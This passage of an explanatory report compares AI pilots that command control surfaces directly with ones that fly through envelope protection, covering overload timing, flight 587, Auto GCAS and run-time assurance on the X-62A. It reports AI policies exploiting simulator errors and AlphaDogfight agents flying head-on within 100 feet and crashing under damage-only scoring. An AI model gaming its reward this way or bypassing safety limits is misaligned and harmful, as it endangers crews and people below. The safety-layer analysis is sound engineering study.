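The rate of mistaken overrides therefore matters. According to the ATSB, the Qantas flight was the only known case of this fault pushing the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. If an AI wrongly judged the protection to be faulty once in a million hours, it would switch off working protection about 28 times for every flight that pitched down in this way. Other sensor faults would add to the cases that need an override, and many mistaken overrides would be harmless because the aircraft would not be near its limits, but the AI would still have to be extremely reliable for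 the override to do more good than harm.

A deep-stall override is much easier to justify than an override of the load limit, which can break an undamaged aircraft as soon as the AI uses it. At a 60° angle of attack, the limiter has already failed to prevent the stall, so suspending it removes very little protection. If the override works only at such extreme angles, triggering it by mistake in normal flight has no effect.

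## What can go wrong when an AI is able to exceed the limits?

An AI connected below the flight envelope protection can overload the aircraft, make it depart from controlled flight or set it oscillating, sometimes faster than a person can react. If its training simulator has errors, the AI can also learn to leave the flight envelope for no real benefit. Connecting the AI at the stick removes much of this danger, but an aircraft that stays within its limits can still hit the ground or another aircraft.

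### How quickly a faulty command overloads the structure

When the tail moves, the load factor takes a moment to build. The simplest description is a first-order lag, in which the load closes the gap to its final value quickly at first and then more slowly:

*n*(*t*) = *n*c − (*n*c − *n*0) e^(−*t*/τ)

Here *n*0 is the starting load factor, *n*c is the value at which the command would settle, and τ is the time constant, the time needed to close about 63% of the gap. The load reaches a limit *L* after

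*t* = τ ln[(*n*c − *n*0)/(*n*c − *L*)]

Suppose τ is 0.5 seconds and the aircraft is flying level at 1 g when the AI sends a faulty surface command that would settle at 15 g. The load passes 9 g after 0.5 × ln(14/6), or about 0.42 seconds. If the AI makes the same mistake through the stick, the limiter caps the request at 9 g. The load then approaches 9 g as 9 − 8e^(−*t*/0.5) but never passes it.

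In laboratory tests, people take roughly 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a button when a light comes on, but they are waiting for the light and have nothing else to do. The flight recorder of American Airlines flight 587 gives a more realistic figure. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the co-pilot had turned the control wheel most of the way to the right about half a second after turbulence began. The right rudder pedal followed 0.4 seconds later. The co-pilot was probably alert, because similar turbulence had hit the aircraft 15 seconds earlier.

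If a safety pilot disconnected the AI half a second after the faulty command, the aircraft would be at about 9.8 g. After 0.9 seconds, it would be at 12.7 g. Software can intervene sooner than a person. The safety program that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where a pilot deliberately tried to break its limits.

The result depends on the assumptions, so the table changes one at a time.

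| Assumption | Time to pass 9 g |
|---|---|
| Original example: from 1 g towards 15 g, τ = 0.5 s | 0.42 s |
| Command would settle at 12 g | 0.65 s |
| Command would settle at 20 g | 0.27 s |
| Slower aircraft response, τ = 1 s | 0.85 s |
| Faster aircraft response, τ = 0.25 s | 0.21 s |
| Aircraft already turning at 7 g | 0.14 s |

The starting load matters most here, and in a dogfight the aircraft is often already turning hard. But passing 9 g doesn't necessarily break anything, because a structure with a 50% safety margin should survive up to 13.5 g. The load in the original example takes about 1.1 seconds to reach that level.

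In a real aircraft, the load also starts to build more slowly than in a first-order lag, because the tail takes time to move and the nose has inertia. The load can then overshoot, so even with requests capped at 9 g, it could briefly exceed 9 g if the control law did not slow the nose's rotation in time.

### Breaking an aircraft with permitted commands

The co-pilot of flight 587 reacted quickly to turbulence with a series of full, alternating rudder inputs over 6.5 seconds, which broke off the tail fin and destroyed the aircraft. The turbulence alone would have rolled the aircraft only about 10° further into a gentle turn.

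The aircraft was flying at 240 to 251 knots, below its manoeuvring speed of 270 knots. Engineers calculate manoeuvring speed for a single full control movement about one axis, starting from steady flight. They do not allow for repeated reversals, although many pilots believed that no control movement could break an aircraft below that speed. The aircraft also had a limiter that restricted how far the rudder could travel at each speed, but the sequence of rudder movements was unsafe even though each position was within the limit.

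Reversals are dangerous because the aircraft swings past its balance point each time. Suppose that holding full rudder would give a steady sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side) of 1 unit, and that the aircraft overshoots each new balance point by half the distance it travelled to get there:

1. The first full input swings the aircraft to 1.5 units.
2. A reversal at that peak moves the balance point to the other side, 2.5 units away. The aircraft overshoots it by 1.25 and reaches 2.25 units.
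3. The second reversal takes it to about 2.6 units.
4. The third takes it to about 2.8 units, close to the ceiling of 3.

Three reversals produce nearly twice as much sideslip as a single input. On flight 587, the sideslip grew from about 4° to 7° and then to 11° or 12°. The air load on the fin was then between 1.83 and 2.14 times the highest load expected in service, while the design standard required the fin to survive only 1.5 times that load.

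The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) closed this gap by requiring new designs of airliners and larger business jets with powered rudders to withstand a full pedal input followed by three full reversals. Airbus asked the FAA to accept a pilot warning system instead. The FAA refused because pilots had made these reversals when they were busy and startled, and might not respond properly to a warning.

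Manufacturers of fly-by-wire aircraft have met this standard through their control laws, without making the fin stronger. An AI that commanded the rudder below those control laws could remove the protection the fin needs. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' policy swung a small drone's rudder rapidly without breaking the drone, but similar behaviour on an airliner could be catastrophic.

### When the actuators cannot keep up

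Rapid reversals can also require the control surfaces to move faster than the actuators can move them. Suppose a policy commands a tail surface to swing 10° each way, completing one cycle every two seconds. At its fastest, the surface would have to move at about 31° a second. An actuator that can move at 35° a second can follow the command, but one limited to 10° a second reaches only 5° each way and reverses a third of a second late.

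Once the actuator is moving at its maximum rate throughout the cycle, the lag is

φ = arccos[π*R*/(2ω*A*)]

where *R* is the maximum rate, *A* is the commanded swing to each side and ω is 2π times the number of cycles a second. In this example, the lag is 60°. If the policy responds to the weak movement by doubling its command, the tail still moves only 5° each way, but the lag grows to about 75°. A stronger correction therefore arrives later without moving the tail any further.

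This kind of delay contributed to the crash of an early Gripen, a fly-by-wire fighter, at a display over Stockholm in 1993. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes how the pilot rolled sharply to level the wings. The control surfaces reached the end of their travel and then their maximum rate. The aircraft rolled further than expected, so the pilot reversed the stick, which demanded still more movement. The actuators were already moving at full speed and could not also make the automatic corrections that kept the aircraft stable. The delay between moving the stick and the nose responding rose from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. The rolling oscillation became a pitch-up to a high angle of attack, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds.

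If the swing repeats every two seconds, increasing the delay from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds would raise a correction's lag from 18° to 144°, close to the 180° at which the correction reinforces the swing.

The Gripen pilot was using the stick, so a high-level interface doesn't rule out this failure. It does let engineers design the control law to slow down excessive requests and keep some actuator movement in reserve for stability. An AI that commands the surfaces directly has to keep that reserve itself and share the surfaces between tasks such as pitch and roll. On a Tornado, a European strike aircraft, the control system gave pitch priority over roll when the tail was moving at its maximum rate, so the pilot's roll corrections did not reach the tail.

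Gradual testing can miss the problem. A test team flew an F-14 fighter with a backup control system that cut the tail's maximum rate of movement from 35° to 10° a second. The aircraft handled well until it was about five feet from a tanker's refuelling basket, but when the probe made contact, the aircraft began to oscillate violently. It rose above the tanker's tail and banked 90° before the probe came free. On a later flight with a similar loss of control, instruments showed that the pilot's control inputs tripled just before contact. A policy could likewise fly smoothly through many gentle tests and fail on the first one that needs slightly larger commands.

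### Departure and recoverability

At lower speeds, a faulty command is more likely to make the aircraft depart from controlled flight than to break its structure. The F-16 in the earlier example would lose directional stability just before reaching 9 g if it had no limiter.

An aircraft that has exceeded its limits is in a recoverable state if some available manoeuvre can return it to safe flight without the aircraft breaking or hitting anything on the way. Flight 587 was recoverable until its fin broke. According to the NTSB, the aircraft's natural stability would have brought the sideslip back to nearly zero if the co-pilot had stopped making the inputs.

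An aircraft without natural stability is less forgiving. Suppose an error in angle of attack, *x*, doubles every half second if nothing corrects it, and full nose-down tail reduces it by 20° a second. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − 20

where *a* = ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 per second. The two terms are equal at about 14°. Below that error, full nose-down tail can bring the nose back. Above it, the nose keeps rising.

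If a faulty command holds the tail fully nose-up instead, and the tail is equally powerful in both directions, the aircraft goes from its balance point to that 14° boundary in half a second. A more powerful tail would not give the AI more time, because it would move the boundary further away but also push the aircraft towards it faster. The model leaves out the nose's inertia and changes in the aerodynamics at high angles, so the half-second is only a rough estimate. A real F-16 that pitches up too far may settle into the deep stall.

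The interface affects which dangerous states the AI can reach and which it can escape. For example, pulling out of a 60° dive at 500 knots takes about 1,340 feet at 9 g and 980 feet at 12 g. A half-second lag in building up the load adds roughly 365 feet in either case. These figures assume that the limiter works and that the AI knows the right manoeuvre.

| Starting state | Stick-level commands with a 9 g limiter | Direct surface commands |
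|---|---|---|
| Deep stall, high above the ground | Not recoverable | Recoverable by rocking the nose |
| 60° dive, 2,000 feet above the ground | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| 60° dive, 1,500 feet above the ground | Not recoverable | Recoverable if the wing can produce 12 g and the structure survives it |
| 60° dive, 1,000 feet above the ground | Not recoverable | Not recoverable at 12 g |

Direct commands make more states recoverable because they allow manoeuvres that the limiter blocks. But in the dive, the extra 3 g saves only about 360 feet, which the aircraft covers in half a second. An AI that started its pull-out half a second earlier would save the same distance without overloading the structure. Direct commands also let the AI put a healthy aircraft into states that the limiter normally prevents, such as the deep stall.

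An interface that accepts only a heading, altitude and speed gives the AI less control over a recovery. If the aircraft is upside down, the AI can request level flight, but lower-level software has to work out the manoeuvre.

### How simulator errors can reward dangerous flying

An AI may also learn to leave the envelope during training. Training favours whatever earns the highest reward in the simulator, including manoeuvres that work only because of its errors.

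Suppose a policy tries 1,000 manoeuvres inside the envelope and 1,000 outside it, all equally good in reality. The simulator's score for each manoeuvre has a random error, with a standard deviation of 1% inside the envelope and 10% outside it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score inside the envelope will be about 3% too high, and the highest score outside it about 32% too high. The policy will therefore learn a manoeuvre outside the envelope that is no better in a real aircraft than the ones inside it.

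Large errors are likely beyond the limits because the airflow becomes much harder to predict. The investigators of flight 587 had a standard model of fin loads, based on wind-tunnel data. At the angles the aircraft reached, air was separating from parts of the fin, so the model could overestimate the load. Even after Airbus calculated the airflow in detail, estimates of the bending load when the fin broke ranged from 1.58 to 1.84 million newton-metres, with a further 5% uncertainty either way. If a training simulator underestimated such a load, a policy could learn a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft.

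The co-pilot of flight 587 may also have learned from a misleading simulator. In one of the airline's exercises, the simulator suppressed the effect of the controls while the aircraft rolled to a 90° bank. The NTSB concluded that this could have taught pilots to expect little initial response from large wheel and pedal movements, but the real aircraft responded immediately.

DARPA's programme manager, Col. Dan Javorsek, raised a similar concern about the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* quotes him suggesting that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage. No public analysis has confirmed this suspicion.

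The contest's simulator also gave agents perfect information. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), which describes the agent that finished second, reports that the measurements contained no sensor noise. A policy trained on such data could learn to rely on tiny differences in an opponent's position that a real sensor could not detect.

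If engineers include an accurate copy of the limiter in the simulator, a policy that flies through the stick will seldom go beyond the limits, where the simulator is least accurate. It can still exploit simulator errors inside the envelope, such as drag that is too low. A policy that commands the control surfaces directly can explore the whole region beyond the limits, unless its training penalises doing so.

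### Unsafe flying within the limits

An aircraft can crash without exceeding its load or angle-of-attack limits. Flight envelope protection is based on the aircraft's own state, such as its speed and angle of attack, and usually does not account for hills or other aircraft. In the 60° dive, an AI that waits until 1,500 feet to pull out at 9 g will hit the ground even if the limiter works correctly.

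The AI can also use up the aircraft's speed. Suppose that in a hard turn, drag exceeds thrust by half the aircraft's weight. The aircraft then loses about 9.5 knots every second, and slows from 450 to 300 knots in about 16 seconds. If the most its wing could produce at 450 knots was 9 g, it can produce only 4 g at 300. The AI has obeyed every limit, but it can no longer turn hard enough to avoid an opponent or perhaps a hillside.

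Some agents flew dangerously in this way in the AlphaDogfight Trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest as a test of whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The winner, built by Heron Systems, flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. US training rules normally require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid this kind of head-on attack. Other agents flew into the ground, and one of the four finalists did so three times on the last day.

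DIGIT reports that Heron's agent had to stay within what a human could do in an F-16, including limits on g. But Defense News reports that the agents had not learned such rules, so it is unclear how strictly the simulation enforced them. The head-on approach was dangerous either way, because an aircraft can fly straight at another at 1 g.

The scoring helps explain these tactics. An agent scored by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

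*D* = (3,000 − *d*)/2,500

In the contest, an agent did five times as much damage each second at 500 feet as at 2,500 feet, and it earned nothing for passing at a safe distance. Pope and colleagues added other rewards during training because the contest's reward was too sparse to learn from, but the contest scored only damage. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, two aircraft cover the last 500 feet in 0.28 seconds, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.

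The contest did enforce one safety rule by making an agent lose if it flew below 1,000 feet. Some agents still kept crashing, so a penalty in the scoring was not enough to guarantee safe flight.

DARPA later trained and tested its agents for compliance with safety rules. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that, according to the agency, the agents broke no training rules during the X-62A's dogfights in 2023. This suggests training can greatly reduce the behaviour seen in 2020, but the evidence comes from a few flights and from the agency that ran the programme.

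## What does the choice mean for a pilot on board?

Limits that protect an aircraft's structure can still allow a pilot to black out. The F-16's limiter permits 9 g for as long as the wing and engine can sustain it, which may be longer than a person can. When a human pilot blacks out, their hand usually relaxes on the stick and the pull ends, but an AI keeps pulling. A crewed aircraft therefore needs limits chosen for the person as well as the structure, whether the AI connects at the stick or below it. If the AI bypasses the envelope protection, the pilot may also get the aircraft back after it has already departed from controlled flight.

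### What acceleration does to a person

In a hard turn, a pilot's blood becomes heavier. The brain is about 30 centimetres above the heart, and pushing blood up that far takes roughly 23 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) of pressure for each g. A heart pumping at an average pressure of 100 mmHg could no longer supply the brain at a little over 4 g. Blood also collects in the legs, so less returns to the heart, as *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* explains.

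Fighter pilots counter this by wearing an inflatable suit that squeezes the legs and abdomen, and by tensing their muscles and straining against their own breath. *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness* describes South Korean air force training in a centrifuge, where the load rose by 6 g a second to 9 g and stayed there for 15 seconds. Some aviators lost consciousness even with the suit and the straining. In surveys of fighter aircrew, 8.2% of 594 Chinese, 9% of 65 Australian and 14.8% of 809 British respondents said they had lost consciousness this way in flight.

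The g-force a person can tolerate depends on its direction. People can withstand much more when it acts from chest to back, as it does for an astronaut lying down at launch, because the heart and brain are then at nearly the same height. Pushing the nose down hard drives blood into the head, and most people can bear only 2 or 3 g of that, so human pilots often roll upside down and pull into a dive instead. An AI has no aerodynamic reason to do the same, so its developers would have to limit hard pushes or penalise them in training.

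The pilot gets less warning when the load builds quickly. When it builds slowly, vision narrows and turns grey before the pilot loses consciousness, and the body has time to raise its blood pressure. When it builds quickly, the brain runs for a few seconds on the oxygen it already holds and then stops working. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* puts the average time to unconsciousness at 9.7 seconds for loads above 5 g that build rapidly. It compares this with an average of 12.65 seconds in a US Navy study of 935 people, where the load built more slowly, to an average of 5.3 g. When researchers stopped the blood supply to the brain with a pressure cuff around the neck, people stayed conscious for 6 to 7 seconds. A two-second pull can therefore be harmless at a load that would make the same person lose consciousness if it lasted for ten.

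*The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* covers 760 cases of lost consciousness. People were unconscious for 10.4 seconds on average (range 1 to 38), and they woke sooner when the G-load dropped faster. Recovery continues after waking. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), complete incapacity lasts 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery. An aircraft in a 30° dive at 400 knots loses about 340 feet a second, or more than 9,000 feet in those 27 seconds.

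The neck is at risk even if the pilot stays awake. At 9 g, a head and helmet totaling 7 kilograms weigh as much as 63 kilograms normally would. Pilots can settle their heads against the seat before they pull, but not if an AI pulls while they are looking over one shoulder. If the load builds with the half-second lag used earlier, it passes 5 g about a third of a second after the command, which leaves hardly any time to turn the head and brace.

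### Limits for the person as well as the airframe

In May 2016, an F-16 trainee with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The load was within the aircraft's 9 g limit, so it did not trigger the limiter. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the trainee usually noticed tunnel vision first but had no warning that day.

The limiter has no timer and doesn't measure the pilot's condition. It normally doesn't need to, because the pilot eases off when their vision dims or lets go of the stick after a blackout. In the Korean training, staff treated releasing the stick as one sign that someone had lost consciousness. On an F-16, releasing the stick brings the request back towards 1 g, which helps the pilot wake sooner. An AI that held the turn would keep blood away from the pilot's brain.

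An AI can also use the full permitted load repeatedly, while a pilot who has to strain against each pull gets tired. At a constant 450 knots, an aircraft turning at 9 g takes about eight seconds to reverse its direction. In studies at around 6 g, people who wore no g-suit and did not strain stayed conscious for about that long on average.

Engineers could limit the peak load, its duration and how fast it builds, and have the AI warn the pilot before it pulls. These measures differ greatly in what they cost in turning performance:

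- **Lowering the peak from 9 to 7 g** reduces the rate of turn by about 22% at a given speed.
- **Limiting the build-up to 6 g a second**, the rate in the Korean training, costs about 4° of turn at 400 knots, compared with a load that builds with a half-second lag.
- **Sounding a tone one second before the pull** costs about 24° at 400 knots if the aircraft flies straight while it waits. Sounding it as the aircraft starts to roll would recover part of this, because the roll comes before the pull.

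A slower build-up has little downside, but it doesn't prevent a blackout if the load then stays high. Preventing that requires a limit on how long the load stays high, which could allow 9 g for a few seconds and then require a period at a lower load. Such a limit is easy to apply at the stick level, where the AI already requests a load factor. If the AI commands the tail directly, the limiter first has to predict what load each tail angle will produce.

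The right limits also depend on who is on board. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the X-62A manoeuvred at more than 550 miles an hour with Frank Kendall in the front seat. A limit that suits a fighter pilot in regular training could be too high for a visitor. The VENOM team planned to examine this problem in its simulator tests, which covered aggressive manoeuvres within the pilot's physiological limits.

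### How Auto GCAS takes control

The Arizona trainee survived because software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flew the aircraft out of the dive. Auto GCAS takes control from an F-16's pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) traces the system to the mid-1980s, when engineers needed a safeguard for a research F-16 that was testing automated attack manoeuvres.

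Warnings alone had failed. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. A warning that sounds early enough for a slow pilot to react will also sound often when nothing is wrong, so pilots learn to ignore it or switch it off.

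Auto GCAS repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and places it on a stored map of the terrain.
2. It scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides the area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, by rolling until the wings are level and then pulling 5 g.
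4. If that path touches the ground profile, it commands the recovery.

The system acts only when escape is about to become impossible. In tests, pilots flew at the ground at many dive and bank angles and did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the system to act later than that, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, so that it would not interrupt deliberate low flying.

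Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, can overrule the pilot without bypassing the inner control loop, which keeps the aircraft stable and sets the surface angles. On F-16s with digital flight computers, the recovery software sits with the autopilot and sends pitch, roll and yaw commands to the inner loop. At times it cancels the pilot's inputs. For older F-16s with analogue computers, Griffin and colleagues added the recovery commands to the stick and pedal signals before these reached the existing control law. They left that law unchanged, partly to avoid certifying it again.

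Its three requirements, in strict order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission, and to prevent a collision. If a recovery might break either of the first two, the system stays inactive. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains that doing no harm includes never causing a departure from controlled flight and never manoeuvring outside the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies the same principle to a newer design, whose recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the structure or cause uncontrollable flight.

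### The record of Auto GCAS

In the latest dated Air Force count, from 2022, the service credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022), published that November, counted 11 F-16s and quoted the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety as saying that 15 people were alive because of the system. Two undated pages cover only the F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

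The disagreement is partly about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Safety Center credits the software with all three F-22 cases, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In a 2016 case, a disoriented pilot heard the system's alert at 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered without an automatic manoeuvre. The F-22's version is simpler because it uses a minimum altitude the pilot sets in advance instead of scanning the terrain.

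More air forces now want the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two types of carrier aircraft. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over even if the pilot is unconscious.

The record is good evidence that software can take control from a pilot at the last moment without exceeding the aircraft's limits. The system limits its pull to 5 g, so it has to start the recovery sooner. In the earlier example of a 60° dive at 500 knots, a 5 g pull has to begin about 1.7 seconds before a 9 g one would. The system's prediction already allows for this because it is based on a 5 g pull. A conscious pilot can still pull harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled off 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the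 automatic recovery would have.

Pilots came to accept the system, although many had disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft. They probably accepted it largely because it rarely interferes. Before the Air Force adopted it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. That record is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, and it applies only to the conditions they tested.

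Auto GCAS is a much easier case than an AI pilot. Engineers wrote its rules, it has one standard manoeuvre, and it gives control back within seconds. An AI that flies a whole dogfight makes thousands of choices, and the success of a single 5 g pull is little evidence that those choices are safe for the person on board.

### Taking the aircraft back

With an AI pilot, control has to pass in the other direction, and there are several ways to arrange it.

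| Method | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The pilot presses it | The pilot has to be conscious and able to reach it |
| Stick force | The pilot pushes or pulls harder than a set amount | A slumped or jolted pilot could trigger it by accident |
| Automatic disconnection | The aircraft approaches a monitored limit | The pilot may not be ready to fly |

A switch has to be under the pilot's fingers. At 9 g, a 4-kilogram arm feels as heavy as 36 kilograms normally would, so the pilot might not be able to reach a switch on the instrument panel when it is needed.

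The position of the controls may also not match what the aircraft is doing. Suppose the AI is holding 7 g while the pilot's hand rests on a centred stick. If the pilot disconnects the AI and the stick takes effect at once, the commanded load falls to 1 g. With a half-second lag in the aircraft's response, the actual load drops to about 3 g in half a second, and the aircraft stops turning hard even if the pilot wanted to continue the turn. Designers can blend the two commands over a second or so, but the pilot lacks full control during the blend.

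When a safety trip disconnects the AI on the X-62A, it also stabilises the aircraft before transferring control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He called this disconcerting but said the trips protect the aircraft very well. The school rated all of these AI flight tests as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

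Stabilising the aircraft before handing it over matters because the pilot needs time to understand the situation. The best measurements of how long a pilot takes to regain control come from the studies of lost consciousness, and the Air Force has published no takeover times from the X-62A or VENOM flights. The 1.5-second margin from the Auto GCAS tests is probably too short for a takeover, because those pilots were already flying and knew they were heading for the ground. A pilot who has been watching an AI must notice the problem, work out which way up the aircraft is and choose a response. The Arizona trainee reported about a second of confusion after waking, before seeing the ground and pulling up.

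The pilot may also get out of practice at flying by hand. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a US safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and weaker hand-flying skills contribute to fatal crashes in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The warning applies less to test pilots, who fly by hand often, than to the ordinary squadron pilots who might one day supervise an AI.

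The interface determines how bad a state the aircraft can be in when the pilot takes over. If the AI's commands pass through a working limiter, the aircraft should normally be inside its flight envelope, though it may be upside down or close to the ground. If the AI bypasses the limiter, the pilot may take over an F-16 that is already in a deep stall, and disconnecting the AI won't by itself recover the aircraft.

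### Two people or one

The X-62A usually carries a safety pilot and an engineer. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* shows two people leaving for one of the HAVE HEAT missions in April 2026. The engineer can manage the agent while the safety pilot watches the flying. If one becomes disoriented, the other may notice.

A second person helps much less against high g, because both people feel nearly the same load at the same moment and could black out together. The X-62A's lower load limit helps more. The automatic trips also work without a conscious pilot, although someone still has to fly the aircraft afterwards.

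King reports that VENOM pilots monitor the agents and also make sure that the flight meets its test objectives. On at least some flights, one person does both jobs. The Aviationist calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning the pilot supervises and can step in but does not approve each action. If that pilot loses consciousness, nobody else is there to use the start and stop control.

In that situation, the AI could be the backup. If the pilot stopped responding, the AI could roll the wings level, reduce the load to 1 g and hold a safe altitude for the half-minute or so that the pilot needs to recover. This requires only ordinary heading, altitude and speed commands, plus a reliable way to tell that the pilot is incapacitated. A pressure sensor in the stick or a button that the pilot has to keep pressing might be enough to detect this. If Auto GCAS stays active while the AI is flying,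 it could recover the aircraft from a dive that the AI failed to prevent.

### With nobody on board

Only the structure and the wing limit how hard an uncrewed aircraft can turn, because there is no pilot on board whose blood pressure and neck need protecting. At 450 knots, increasing the load from 9 g to 12 g reduces the radius of a level turn from about 610 metres to 460 metres. To turn at 12 g, the aircraft needs a structure that can carry the load and a speed of at least about 3.5 times its level-flight stalling speed.

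This is a good reason to give an uncrewed aircraft different limits, but a weak reason to remove them. If engineers build an airframe for 12 g, they can set its limiter to 12 g, and the AI can use the extra performance through a stick-level interface. Bypassing the limiter would add only manoeuvres that the airframe cannot safely do or that the limiter blocks by mistake.

The stronger argument is that a mistake does less harm when no pilot is on board. On an empty test range, a team that can accept losing the aircraft can let an AI explore flight near the stall, which nobody would try first with a pilot on board. Copp reported in 2024 that the US Air Force wanted more than 1,000 uncrewed, AI-enabled warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028. But these will sometimes fly with crewed aircraft. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes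 an exercise in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A aircraft. If one of those departed from controlled flight close to a crewed fighter, it would endanger the crew.

Both crewed and uncrewed aircraft put people on the ground at risk. In September 2026, an F-16 crashed near a residential area in Michigan, possibly after hitting a bird. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that the authorities ordered residents to shelter in place. The pilot survived by ejecting, but an ejection seat can't protect anyone below. Air Force Magazine describes an earlier accident in which an F-16 pilot ejected after colliding with a small civilian Cessna, and both people in the Cessna died. An ejection seat also depends on someone deciding to use it, which an unconscious pilot can't do. An uncrewed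 aircraft that an AI has put into a spin over a town could do as much damage as a crewed one, so the case for a bypass is strongest over empty ground.

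## Can a separate safety layer make low-level control acceptable?

On the public evidence, a separate safety layer can make it acceptable to fly AI software that nobody has proved safe, as long as the software sends commands such as a load factor and a roll rate. The X-62A has flown this way since 2022. In 2024, a subtler kind of layer kept the same aircraft close to its limits while a test pilot tried to exceed them. No publicly known flight has used such a layer with an AI that directly moves a full-size aircraft's control surfaces. The layer would have to intervene much earlier, which would remove some of the freedom that makes a low-level connection attractive.

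### How run-time assurance works

Engineers call the approach run-time assurance. A simple, trusted system watches an untrusted controller during the flight and overrules it when necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common arrangement with four parts:

- The primary controller normally flies the aircraft. It can be a person or a neural network.
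- The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.
- The backup controller has a safe response ready at every moment.
- The switching rule determines which command reaches the aircraft, and when the primary controller gets control back.

In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller and the automatic recovery is the backup.

The monitor works with the safe set, the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely. This set is smaller than the set of all states within the limits, because a diving aircraft may be within them now but already too low to pull out.

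For a car approaching a wall, the safe set is easy to calculate. If the brakes can slow the car at *a* metres per second squared and the wall is *d* metres away, the car is safe at any speed up to √(2*ad*) metres per second. With *a* = 6 and *d* = 50, that is about 88 km/h. Weaker brakes would lower the maximum safe speed, so the safe set depends on the backup as well as on the vehicle.

An aircraft can be in so many combinations of speed, attitude and position that engineers often can't calculate all the safe ones in advance. Instead, an onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state, as Auto GCAS does, and start the manoeuvre when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. The simulation covers only a limited time, so it should end in a condition the aircraft can hold, such as a level circle in clear air. Prediction errors have more time to grow in longer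 simulations.

Once engineers have checked the monitor, the backup and the switch, they don't have to repeat those checks every time the AI changes.

### Safety trips on the X-62A

The X-62A's safety trips are the most drastic kind of safety layer, because they disconnect the AI completely. The Air Current reports that the core of the system dates from the late 1990s and that the 2022 upgrade left it unchanged. Bill Gray, who was a safety pilot in DARPA's dogfighting programme, told the outlet that not changing the trips was "hugely important", because the team was giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots".

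The trips also made the work faster. During the December 2022 flights, engineers switched between AI programs on board in minutes. The team could also fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems, which an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited to the trips. A mistake in the new version should at worst cause a trip. According to Kohler, the lack of such independent control was one reason aviation had long prohibited machine learning in these systems.

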